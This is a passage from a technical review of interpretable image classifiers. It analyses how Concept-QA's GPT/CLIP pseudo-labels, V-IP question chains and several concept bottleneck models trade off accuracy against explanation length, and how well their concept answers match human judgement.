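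2. If the reply is "no", set the pseudo-label to 0 without looking at the image.
3. If the reply is "yes" or "depends", use the CLIP score, rescaled within the image.

GPT only has to judge pairs of classes and concepts. For ImageNet there are about 4.5 million of these, compared with 5.8 billion pairs of images and concepts.

Let $s(y,C)$ be 1 if GPT considers concept $C$ salient for class $y$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c(x,C)$ be the CLIP score. The pseudo-label is

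$$\hat{P}(C \mid x, y) = s(y,C)\; r(x,C), \qquad r(x,C) = \frac{c(x,C) - \min_{C'} c(x,C')}{\max_{C'} c(x,C') - \min_{C'} c(x,C')}.$$

The minimum and maximum are over all the concepts on the list. (The paper's description of the steps treats "depends" like "yes", whereas its formula sets $s$ to 1 only for "yes".)

The paper uses tigers as an example. Knowing that an image shows a tiger is enough to make "a garment" unlikely, but judging "white" requires looking at the image, because some tigers are white. The table shows this for an orange tiger standing in tall grass, with invented scores and replies.

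| Concept | CLIP score | Rescaled | GPT's reply | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black stripes | 0.30 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 |
| orange fur | 0.28 | 0.88 | yes | 0.88 |
| tall grass | 0.26 | 0.75 | no | 0 |
| white | 0.22 | 0.50 | depends | 0.50 |
| a garment | 0.20 | 0.38 | no | 0 |
| a keypad | 0.14 | 0 | no | 0 |

Concept-QA itself takes the CLIP embeddings of an image and a concept, joined into a list of 1,024 numbers, and passes them through five layers to get a probability $p$ that the concept is present. One network handles every concept, since the concept is part of the input. Training minimises the cross-entropy between $p$ and the pseudo-label,

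$$-\hat{P}\log p - (1-\hat{P})\log(1-p),$$

averaged over images and summed over concepts. The class isn't part of the input. The paper gives the network's size as 70,000 parameters, although the first layer in its diagram would alone have over 500,000. Either way, it is tiny next to CLIP.

At test time, the answer is yes if $p$ exceeds 0.4, or 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets. The appendix implies that the threshold is also 0.5 for ImageNet. Chains built from these answers are much easier to follow, because a user who reads "scaly skin: yes" knows roughly which images fit, provided that the network's "yes" does indicate scaly skin.

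### What the pseudo-labels teach the network

GPT's reply concerns whether a concept helps people recognise a class, not whether it is visible in the image. In the example, grass is clearly visible behind the tiger, but its pseudo-label is 0 because people don't recognise tigers by grass. A horse's tail could also be labelled 0 if GPT's reply is that tails don't help people recognise horses. These errors mark visible concepts as absent, and the image can't correct them because a "no" from GPT sets the label to 0 regardless of the CLIP score. After a "yes", a low CLIP score can still lower the label. The rule particularly affects the concepts that came from asking GPT-3 what people often see *around* a class, because a salience test tends to reject backgrounds.

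The rescaling causes a different error. It gives one concept in every image a score of 1 and another a score of 0, even if the photograph shows nothing on the list or is too blurred to judge. The scores in between depend on the other concepts on the list. For example, adding "a large striped cat", which scores 0.34 for the tiger photograph, increases the range from 0.16 to 0.20. The pseudo-label for "white" then falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and is no longer above the cut-off.

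More seriously, the labels give the network a reason to recognise the class and recite its typical concepts. With cross-entropy, the best possible output for an image is the average of its pseudo-labels over the classes to which it might belong:

$$p^*(C \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, s(y,C)\, r(x,C) = r(x,C)\; P\big(C \text{ is salient for the class of } x \mid x\big).$$

The second factor is a classification problem. To match its training labels for "tall grass?", the network has to determine whether the image belongs to a class for which GPT labeled grass as salient. It can do this even without the class as an input, because the CLIP embedding contains most of the necessary information. A linear classifier trained on the same kind of embedding predicts the correct ImageNet class for 80% of test images.

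For an obvious tiger, the second factor is close to 1 for "orange fur" and close to 0 for "tall grass". An ideally trained network would answer no for grass however much of it is visible. It would answer yes for any typical tiger feature whose CLIP score is more than 40% of the way from the image's lowest score to its highest. If a white tiger scores 0.21 for "orange fur" on the scale in the table, the rescaled value is 0.44 and the answer is yes. The real network is small and only approximates this ideal, so how much it recites the typical features of a class has to be tested. Its wrong answer about the shark living near water shows that it doesn't just reproduce what people know about a class, though GPT may have labelled that concept as not salient for sharks.

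Chattopadhyay and colleagues concede part of this. In their list of limitations, they say that the pseudo-labels assume the class object is the focal point of the image, which restricts the method to image classification. This limitation covers the case of the grass behind the tiger. They also accept that relying on GPT and CLIP without human labels reduces accuracy, and propose labelling a small part of the data by hand. Their list doesn't include the rescaling or the incentive to recognise the class first.

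### Cost in 2024

Chattopadhyay and colleagues could have used a large visual question-answering model instead of Concept-QA, with no need for pseudo-labels, but decided against it because of the computing time. Concept-QA took about 0.04 seconds per question and image, while the better version of BLIP-2 took 1.52 seconds. A chain of 50 questions would therefore take about 2 seconds with Concept-QA and 76 seconds with BLIP-2.

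The difference in speed is larger during training, because V-IP needs answers to many random questions about every training image. One pass through ImageNet would take an estimated 0.5 GPU hours with Concept-QA and 4,128 with BLIP-2. Large models were also too slow to produce the training labels for Concept-QA. The next table compares the GPU hours used by the paper's labelling method and by InstructBLIP, a model related to BLIP-2.

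| Dataset | Training images | Hours with GPT and CLIP | Hours with InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | about 6,000 | 20 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.2 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 12 | 266 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 600 | 37,344 |
| Places365 | 1.8 million | 83 | 25,650 |

Although InstructBLIP is a large model, it cost less than the GPT method on the bird dataset. Its cost depends on the number of images, whereas the GPT method's cost depends mainly on the number of classes, and the dataset has 200 classes but only about 6,000 training images.

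"GPU hours" is also a misleading unit for the GPT method, because nearly all of the 600 hours was spent waiting for OpenAI's service. GPT took one to two minutes to answer for 200 concepts and one class. The ImageNet concept list needs 23 such requests per class, so 1,000 classes take between about 380 and 770 hours. Sending requests in parallel would have shortened the wait.

The figures for the large models can't be combined either. At 1.52 seconds per answer, labelling ImageNet would take about 2.4 million hours. The estimate of 37,344 hours implies roughly 0.02 seconds per answer, because it is for a different model that processed questions in batches of 100. The comparison explains why researchers in 2024 wanted a small answering network, but it doesn't reliably show how long labelling would take with newer models and hardware.

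Concept-QA does most of its computation on each image only once. The code published by Chattopadhyay and colleagues precomputes and saves the CLIP embeddings of the ImageNet and Places365 images, so only the small network has to run for each question.

### Labels from object detectors

Some question-asking classifiers still use CLIP as their answering model, including Kolek and colleagues' 2025 classifier with learned questions. But recent concept bottleneck models increasingly get their training labels from *open-vocabulary object detectors*, which take an image and a phrase and draw a box around each region that matches the phrase. A question-asking classifier could train its answering model on the same labels.

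Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use the detector from *Grounding DINO* (2023). Each box comes with a confidence $t$, and they discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold $T$. The label for concept $C$ in image $x$ is then

$$o(x,C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a box for } C \text{ has } t > T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Srivastava and colleagues remove a concept from the list if it has no box in any training image. This deals with some problems that the CLIP-based filters left. A concept like "loud music", which they found in the label-free model, should rarely get a confident box. The labels also don't depend on rescaling, so a photograph that shows none of the concepts can have 0 for all of them.

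The detector only labels the training images. Srivastava and colleagues then train a layer on top of an ordinary image network to predict the labels, and this layer supplies the concept scores at test time. It doesn't output boxes, so a user who sees a high score for "red legs" can't check where the model found them. To vary the training data, the researchers also crop images to a randomly chosen box and set the label of that box's concept to 1 and all others to 0. A crop of a bird's head teaches the network to recognise the head without the rest of the bird, but other concepts visible in the crop, such as the beak, are wrongly labelled as absent.

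The labels still depend on the class. For each image, Srivastava and colleagues run the detector only on the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. Every other concept gets a 0, whether or not it is visible. If the list for tigers doesn't include grass, grass behind a tiger is labelled absent, as it was in the Concept-QA example. The network can again match the labels better by working out the class first.

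*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) labels images in the same way with another detector, OWLv2. Its appendix reports a check of 453 image–concept pairs, in which people judged 90.7% of the detector's positive labels correct. People also checked concepts that scored high in the trained model but were not on the list for the image's class. They found 72.9% of these in the images, so treating them as absent is often wrong.

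The appendix recommends *masking*, which leaves these concepts out of the training loss instead of labelling them 0. On ImageNet this barely affected accuracy (81.4% against 81.9%), but the number of unlisted concepts with a score above 0.5 rose by an average of 106 per image. It isn't clear how many of those are correct. With masking, the network learns about "stripes" only from classes whose lists include stripes, such as zebras and tigers. It may never be trained on a car as an example of something without stripes, which could make it predict stripes too often.

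Detectors also tend to overemphasise single nouns in a phrase and neglect words for relations, according to *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025). OWLv2 learned partly by matching short runs of words from captions with regions of the image, and such a match can succeed on the noun alone.

The 2026 appendix tests this with 236 pairs of phrases about everyday photographs. Both phrases in a pair name the same things, but only one is true of the photograph, as with "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". The appendix compares OWLv2 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text.

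| | GPT-4o | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| True phrase ranked above the false one | 82.6% | 53.8% |
| True phrases accepted | 89.4% | 99.6% |
| False phrases accepted | 19.5% | 97.0% |

OWLv2 did little better than guessing, which would rank the true phrase first half the time. GPT-4o had an advantage because it also wrote the phrases, although it did not have the captions when it judged the images. The test covered actions and relations, not the colours and parts that make up most question lists. If the preference for nouns extends to colours and parts, a detector might draw a box for "yellow tips on the wings" around any pair of wings.

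### Multimodal models that state their own evidence

Current multimodal models can answer free-form questions about an image without training on concepts. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) uses three families of these models: Qwen3-VL, Gemma3 and InternVL3.5. Its method resembles a concept bottleneck but has no fixed list of questions.

The model first receives an image and a question and writes down up to five relations that bear on the answer, such as "a cat – stands on – moss-covered branch", each with an importance score between 0 and 1. The program then removes the image, and the model has to answer from the relations alone. For each relation $r_k$, it computes how probable every possible next word $w$ is, and the program multiplies these probabilities:

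$$p(w) \propto \prod_k p(w \mid r_k, \text{question})^{\,s_k}.$$

The weights $s_k$ are the importance scores, scaled to sum to 1. A word needs support from all the important relations to rank first.

Removing the image matters because a model that still has it may not use the evidence it has written. Yamaguchi and Nishida tested this on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, by replacing the written evidence with evidence from unrelated examples. When Qwen3-VL answered without the image, the swap lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 12.4%. When it reasoned in the usual way and kept the image, accuracy fell only from 52.0% to 26.1%. The final answer therefore depends much more on the written evidence in their method.

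This dependence lowers accuracy. Qwen3-VL got 60.7% right on GQA when it answered directly from the image, but 46.7% when it had to answer from a list of up to ten separate concepts, so relations recover some of the lost accuracy, but not all. The method is also slower. On a harder benchmark, it took 7.9 seconds per question on an H100 data-centre GPU, compared with 1.2 seconds for a direct answer.

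For a question-asking classifier, the larger difference is how the evidence is chosen. V-IP picks each question using only the earlier answers. Here, as in matching pursuit, the model chooses with the whole image available, so it can recognise the answer first and then write it into the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what type of food is on the plate near the fork, and the evidence includes "pancake – is on – plate". The bottleneck works as designed because the answer comes from the stated relations, but the model had recognised the pancake before writing them. A fixed list of yes/no questions makes this harder, as long as it doesn't include the class names.

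## Accuracy and length of the explanations

A classifier needs no human concept labels if GPT-3 supplies the question list, Concept-QA answers the questions and a V-IP querier chooses which ones to ask. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained this combination on all five datasets and stopped each chain once the posterior had settled. The table compares the accuracy at that point with the accuracy when the classifier gets the answer to every question on the list. It also includes a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained directly on the CLIP image embedding that Concept-QA uses. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

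| Dataset | Average questions | Accuracy at stopping | Accuracy with all answers | Linear probe | Lost by stopping early | Lost by using answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3 | 77.3% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| CUB-200 | 24.7 | 67.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet | 49.6 | 68.2% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 5.6 | 6.4 |
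| Places365 | 32.1 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 5.0 | 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the explanation barely reduces accuracy. On birds, it reduces accuracy by 13 points, mostly because 208 yes/no answers replace the embedding. A better selection rule or a longer chain could recover at most 3.8 of those points. On ImageNet, replacing the embedding and stopping early reduce accuracy about equally, while on Places365 stopping early reduces it more.

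The split is approximate. A non-linear classifier might be more accurate on the embedding than the linear probe is, in which case using answers lowers accuracy by more than the table shows. Also, for ImageNet and Places365, the second stage of training used histories of at most 500 answers, so the networks were trained less on the full lists and their accuracy with all answers may be too low.

Using CLIP also lowers accuracy. An image network of the same design as CLIP's, trained fully on each dataset, reaches 99.0% on CIFAR-10, 91.9% on CIFAR-100, 90.6% on birds, 84.2% on ImageNet and 58.2% on Places365. On birds, the question chain is 23.6 points less accurate than this network, and 10.6 of those points come from relying on CLIP's embedding. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe their accuracy as close to that of the ordinary networks on every dataset except the birds. That is fair for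 CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the classifier is 16 points behind when it stops asking questions.

### The trade-off curve

Each row of the table depends on the chosen stopping threshold. A stricter threshold gives longer chains and higher accuracy. Plotting accuracy against average chain length over many thresholds gives a trade-off curve for each classifier, and comparing two classifiers by their curves is fairer than comparing a single point from each.

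Chattopadhyay and colleagues used such curves to compare answering models, training a separate V-IP classifier for each:

- **CLIP scores** did worse than Concept-QA on all five datasets, apart from a small region of very short, inaccurate chains on CIFAR-10.
- **CLIP scores turned into yes/no answers** also did worse on all five, with either of the two threshold rules.
- **BLIP-2**, which was too slow for ImageNet and Places365, did worse than Concept-QA on CIFAR-10 and much worse on birds. On CIFAR-100, Concept-QA was ahead for short chains and BLIP-2 for long ones.

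Concept-QA's advantage over the raw CLIP scores is surprising because a yes/no answer provides at most one bit of information, whereas a score can provide more, and the V-IP networks can use all of it. Concept-QA's answers must therefore be more closely related to the class. They may describe the image better, but Concept-QA was also trained on pseudo-labels that, unlike CLIP's scores, depended on each image's class.

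Besides using different answers, the versions with CLIP scores had different V-IP networks and, on the three smaller datasets, trained for 5,500 passes through the data instead of 300 or 400. Each curve also uses the stopping rule that worked best for that classifier.

### Is a chain of fifty questions short?

The ImageNet classifier asks only about 1% of its 4,523 questions per image, but its chains are still long compared with the theoretical minimum. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes at least 9.97 yes/no answers on average, and the classifier asks five times as many while misclassifying almost a third of the images. On CIFAR-10, the chains are only 1.7 times the minimum length.

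Some of the excess comes from the stopping rule. Questioning ends only after the drop in entropy has stayed below 0.127 for four questions in a row, or ten for ImageNet and Places365, so the last ten questions about an ImageNet photograph hardly change the posterior. The reported lengths may omit some of these final questions, in which case the complete chains are longer than the table shows. On CIFAR-10, getting from ten equally likely classes to near certainty takes about three answers on average, and four more questions would bring a typical chain to about seven, but the reported average is 5.5.

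Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify short explanations by Occam's razor, preferring the shorter of two explanations with the same accuracy. They did not test how long a chain of questions people can follow, and the only human judgements in the paper are their own. To evaluate the answering models, they decided whether particular concepts were present in photographs, which took about 20 minutes for 500 decisions, or 2.4 seconds each. At that speed, checking a 50-question chain against its photograph would take roughly two minutes, which is reasonable for a medical image but impractical for thousands of holiday photographs.

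Checking the answers is also easier than following the reasoning, because a user who reads the whole chain has to decide whether each question makes sense, and some in the shark example don't. Once only three kinds of shark remain, the classifier rules out the hammerhead by asking about "a hard, spiny shell", a neck extending from the body and small, beady eyes. The paper calls these characteristics of a hammerhead, but no shark has a shell. The last question, whether the animal has a "stocky body", is a sensible way to separate a great white from the slimmer tiger shark.

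An explanation could show only the answers that moved the posterior most, as the 2022 paper did for its 125-question headline example. But the shortened chain is no longer sufficient, because the hidden answers also affected the prediction. It might be better to group the questions by what they settle, such as "is it an animal?", "which kind?" and "which shark?", and let the user open each group.

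### Weighted sums with the same number of concepts

Whether 20 or 50 concepts is a lot also depends on how accurate other interpretable classifiers are with that many. Kolek and colleagues compared their classifier with learned questions against four concept bottleneck models. It was the most accurate, with 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.0% and 67.9% for the best bottleneck model, Res-CBM. But it used graded CLIP scores as answers and asked 128 questions on CIFAR-10 and 823 on CIFAR-100, essentially its whole list. The two designs are therefore about equally accurate when the length of the explanation doesn't matter.

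For shorter explanations, researchers usually limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), a measure that Srivastava and colleagues introduced with VLG-CBM. It is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \#\{\,j : w_{yj} \neq 0\,\},$$

where $n$ is the number of classes and $w_{yj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $y$. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), for example, holds this number near 30 for nearly all the models it compares.

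NEC counts weights, so it is the same for every image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) proposes NCC, the average number of concepts needed to account for a chosen share of a prediction. A class might have 40 non-zero weights, while five concepts contribute nearly all of its score on a particular photograph. If the chosen share is 100%, NCC equals NEC.

Neither measure is quite the same as the length of a question chain. The 50 products for the winning class explain its total, but the class won because its total was higher than those of the 999 other classes, which depend on other concepts. A chain of 50 answers determines the probabilities of all the classes. However, each answer is only yes or no, while a weighted sum can use the exact value of every score.

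Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report accuracy at several values of NEC. Their own method uses *hyperbolic* space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so there is room for a tree that keeps branching. Each concept has a cone, wide for a general concept like "building" and narrower for a specific one like "school". A concept's score measures how far inside the cone the image lies:

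$$a = \max\Big(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi}{\omega}\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, $\omega$ is half the cone's width and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. Most concepts therefore score exactly zero.

The next table compares their figures with those for Concept-QA. The numbers in brackets are the linear probe's accuracy on the embedding each method uses.

| Method | CIFAR-100, about 20 concepts | ImageNet, about 50 concepts |
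|---|---|---|
| Question chain with Concept-QA | 77.3% (83.1%) | 68.2% (80.2%) |
| Label-free bottleneck on CLIP | 63.9% (82.6%) | 52.6% (78.5%) |
| Hyperbolic bottleneck | 60.9% (76.3%) | 52.3% (65.4%) |

The question chain is 13 to 16 points more accurate than the label-free model, although their embeddings are about equally good. The hyperbolic model starts from a weaker embedding because its image–text network was trained on 20 million images, compared with 400 million for CLIP. On ImageNet, the hyperbolic model scores 13.1 points below its own linear probe, only slightly more than the question chain's gap of 12.0 points.

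These figures come from two papers with different concept lists, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The label-free baseline's accuracy on ImageNet also rises oddly, from 51.8% with 20 concepts to only 54.0% with 100, then to 73.8% with no limit. A more careful choice of weights might make it much more accurate in between. The question chain's advantage at equal length is therefore plausible but probably smaller than it looks here.

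### Bottlenecks that can stop early

A concept bottleneck can also use different numbers of concepts for different images. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, named after the nested Russian dolls, put the concepts in a fixed order before training. The next concept is always the one with the highest value of

$$I(c_i;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c_j \in S} I(c_i;c_j),$$

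where $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards concepts that are informative about the class, and the second penalises concepts that repeat earlier ones. For instance, once "red breast" is on the list, "red chest" loses most of its value.

A single image network then learns from human labels to predict all the concepts. At the same time, separate linear classifiers learn to predict the class from the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on. Every classifier uses the first few concepts, so training emphasizes them most. A smaller version shares one set of weights among all the classifiers and can stop after any number of concepts, but is slightly less accurate.

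| Concepts used | Birds (112 in all) | LAD (256 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% |
| All | 73.2% | 97.9% |

On birds, 32 concepts do almost as well as all 112, but 32 are far too few on LAD, another collection of images with labelled attributes. The order of the concepts matters a great deal when the list is short. With 8 concepts, the bird classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each species equal weight here) was about 3% in random order, compared with 34% in the chosen order.

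Chen and colleagues mainly study how many concepts an expert must check to correct a wrong prediction. They claim to reduce this number from proportional to $K$, the total number of concepts, to proportional to $\log K$. The proof assumes that the nested lists grow by a factor $r$ from one level to the next, while the chance of needing a level is multiplied by $\gamma < 1$. The number of checks is logarithmic in $K$ if $\gamma = 1/r$ and constant if $\gamma$ is smaller. If $\gamma$ is larger, the number grows as $K^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 1 + \log_r \gamma$.

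The reported fit for birds is $\gamma = 0.9636$. If this is the decay from one level to the next and each level doubles the list, $\alpha$ is about 0.95, so the effort is almost proportional to $K$. The analysis also assumes that the expert stops as soon as the prediction is right. A simulation can check this against the true label, but an expert who knew the label would not need the classifier.

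AnyBottle, by Stammer and colleagues, selects its sparse-autoencoder concepts by comparing two classifiers. The *teacher* is an ordinary classifier trained on the image embeddings, and the *student* can use only the concepts selected so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs on the training images from the selected concepts by least squares, and find the images with the largest errors.
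2. In those images, find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the student.
3. Among the concepts active in those regions, add the one that best accounts for the remaining errors.
4. Retrain the student.

On Imagenette, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. The search ends when the student is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

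The final classifier is trained with *nested dropout*. At each training step, the program picks a random length $l$ and sets every concept after the first $l$ to zero. Training on lists of every length allows the classifier to stop early at test time.

The next table gives the total number of concepts selected and the difference in accuracy from the teacher. The last two columns are for a version in which each concept is only present or absent, as in a yes/no question.

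| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Points from teacher | Concepts, present/absent | Points from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 465 | −4.6 |

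AnyBottle comes within about two points of the teacher on every dataset. The selection procedure helps, since picking concepts at random took 231 concepts on average instead of 145 and ended 2.1 points below the teacher instead of 0.4. The number of concepts needed depends more on how hard the classes are to tell apart than on how many there are. Seven kinds of skin lesion needed far more concepts than 102 kinds of flower. On Imagenette and Dogs-10, recording concepts only as present or absent more than doubles the number needed. The exact strength of a concept evidently carries a lot of information, which a user who reads only the concept's name doesn't get.

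Most images need only part of the list. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, the first 27 concepts or fewer are enough to reach 90% of the final accuracy. In three example photographs from Stammer and colleagues, the classifier needs two concepts to exceed 90% confidence for a gorilla, three to do so for a boxer dog, and 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. These counts appear to include only concepts that are active in the image. The length of a question chain also includes questions answered "no", so the gorilla's two concepts can't be compared directly with the 5.5 questions for CIFAR-10.

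### A fixed order or questions that depend on the answers

A fixed question order makes the explanations longer, by an amount that depends on how widely each concept applies. In the example with the sparrow, crow, trout and shark, choosing each question based on the previous answer takes two questions. The best fixed order takes 2.25 on average, because the classifier sometimes asks whether a fish is black or a bird has gill slits.

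The difference can become much larger. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely classes in 512 pairs, and the two members of each pair, like the trout and the shark, differ only in the answer to a question specific to that pair. If broader questions can halve the remaining pairs each time, an adaptive chain needs nine questions to find the pair and one more to separate its members. A fixed order can't identify a class until it reaches that pair's question. Since the 512 pair questions all have different positions on the list, this takes more than 250 questions on average, whatever the order. Real concepts are rarely this specialised, since "red legs" can help with many birds. But the same effect may partly explain why the first 32 concepts do so badly on LAD.

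In a rough comparison on the bird dataset, the 2022 information pursuit classifier reached 76.7% accuracy with 14.7 questions on average, while the Matryoshka model reached 63.2% with 16 concepts. Both learned their concepts from human labels. With every concept available, the difference is only 3.6 points (76.8% against 73.2%), so most of the 13.5-point difference at short lengths must come from how the two classifiers select and combine concepts. The order of the questions can't explain all of it, because the 2022 classifier also had 312 attributes to choose from, compared with the Matryoshka model's 112, and combined the answers non-linearly.

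Because AnyBottle uses its 34 concepts for Imagenette in a fixed order, an expert can learn them once and then recognise them in every explanation, whereas a question chain may include any of thousands. A short list also makes it easier to notice a concept that shouldn't matter, which is important because AnyBottle selects concepts that reproduce the teacher's decisions. If the teacher relies on snow to recognise polar bears, snow is likely to be on the list.

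A wrong answer also does less damage when the order of questions is fixed. It can distort the class probabilities and delay stopping, but it can't change which questions are asked next, as it did in the shark example, where the classifier went on to ask about snakes.

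## How often the answers agree with human judgement

To find out how many of the answers are wrong, Chattopadhyay and colleagues labelled a sample of image–concept pairs by hand in 2024.

### The Concept-QA annotation study

Every answering system answered every question about 1,000 randomly drawn test images from each of the five datasets. For each system and dataset, 250 image–concept pairs with a yes answer and 250 with a no were sampled for human evaluation. One of the authors looked at each photograph and question and could reply only yes or no. The main text gives a total of 2,500 pairs per dataset, but the appendix gives 2,000. The appendix counts four systems and the results cover five, which would explain the difference at 500 pairs per system.

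The five systems were Concept-QA, CLIP scores with each of the two threshold rules, and two versions of BLIP-2, one built on the language model OPT and the other on FlanT5. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1.

| Dataset | Concept-QA | CLIP, above average | CLIP, rescaled | BLIP-2 (OPT) | BLIP-2 (FlanT5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.50 / 0.27 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.86 / 0.56 |
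| Places365 | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.62 |
| CUB-200 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.41 |

Concept-QA did better than thresholded CLIP on every dataset by both measures. Compared with the better BLIP-2, it was clearly ahead on birds, clearly behind on scenes, and about level on ImageNet. (With 2,500 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy of 87% is about 0.7 points, so a one-point difference means little.)

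### Why accuracy misleads

Most concepts on a list are absent from most photographs, so a system can be right most of the time by always answering no. On CIFAR-100, BLIP-2 with OPT has an accuracy of 86%, six points higher than Concept-QA, but its F1 is only 0.07.

F1 leaves out the correct noes. Let $t$ be the share of all pairs with a correct yes, $f$ the share with a wrong yes, and $m$ the share with a wrong no, where the system missed a visible concept. *Precision* is the share of yeses that are right, $t/(t+f)$. *Recall* is the share of visible concepts that the system finds, $t/(t+m)$. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

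$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + f + m}.$$

The wrong answers make up $f + m = 1 - A$, where $A$ is the accuracy, so the two published numbers determine $t$:

$$t = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}.$$

For Concept-QA on ImageNet, this gives $t = 0.56 \times 0.13 / 0.88 = 0.083$. Concept-QA correctly answered yes for about 8% of the pairs and no for 79%. It was wrong about the other 13%, so it gave more wrong answers than correct yeses. For BLIP-2 with OPT on CIFAR-100, $t$ is about 0.5%, or about 13 of 2,500 pairs.

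The table implies that always answering no would be more accurate than Concept-QA on CIFAR-100 and slightly less accurate on ImageNet. All five systems answered the same pairs, so the share of pairs in which the concept is visible, $t + m$, is the same for each. This share can't be lower than any system's $t$ or higher than any system's $t + f + m$. On CIFAR-100, these limits put it between 7% and 15%, so always answering no would be at least 85% accurate, compared with Concept-QA's 80%. On ImageNet, always answering no would be between 78% and 86% accurate. The same limits imply that Concept-QA found roughly 40% to 60% of the visible concepts in the ImageNet sample.

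### What the sampling and the evaluators do to the figures

The sample includes as many yeses as noes from every system, so it contains more visible concepts than a random sample would. Suppose an answering model finds half of the visible concepts and wrongly answers yes for 5.5% of the absent ones. If the concept is visible in 16% of the pairs, the model has an accuracy of 87% and an F1 of 0.56, like Concept-QA on ImageNet. Of its yeses, 63% are right. If only 2% of the concepts are visible, which is still 90 of the 4,523 on the ImageNet list, accuracy rises to 94%, but only 16% of the yeses are right. The real drop in the share of correct yeses should be smaller than this, because selecting pairs by a model's own yeses also makes its false yeses look more common than they are.

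The study sampled 250 yes answers and 250 no answers from Concept-QA, which would give direct estimates of how often each kind of answer is right. However, the paper reports only the combined results for the pairs from all systems. Even separate figures wouldn't quite apply to a chain of questions, because the questions that the querier picks may be harder to answer than random ones.

Another drawback is that the evaluators were the authors, who had presumably worked with these concept lists for months and may have accepted looser matches than a new user would. The survey form showed only the photograph and the question, which made it harder for them to favour their own system. Their speed is more worrying, since 2.4 seconds is not long to decide whether a small bird has a white "eyeline". The paper also doesn't report whether two evaluators would have given the same answer.

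Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same pairs to test the pseudo-labels used to train Concept-QA. On every dataset, the trained network's accuracy was within 0.01 of that of its training labels, and its F1 was within 0.03. Better labels would therefore probably help more than a better network. On the bird dataset, replacing GPT with Llama 2 lowered the accuracy of the labels from 79% to 62%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that GPT gave far better labels on all five datasets, but in their results Llama 2's labels had higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 (84% against 79%) and a higher F1 on Places365 (0.47 against 0.42).

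### Comparisons with existing human labels

Researchers can also test an answering model on datasets that already have human concept labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* for three models that supply training labels to concept bottlenecks: CLIP, the detector Grounding DINO, and a small version of LLaVA, a visual question-answering model. They gave each model the dataset's own concepts instead of a list from a language model, so a bad list could not cause the errors.

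The bird dataset has 112 concepts. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces and has 39 concepts, such as "smiling" and "pale skin". Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes of a simple object in a room, and its 42 concepts are mostly colours and shapes. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Labels from | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
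| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

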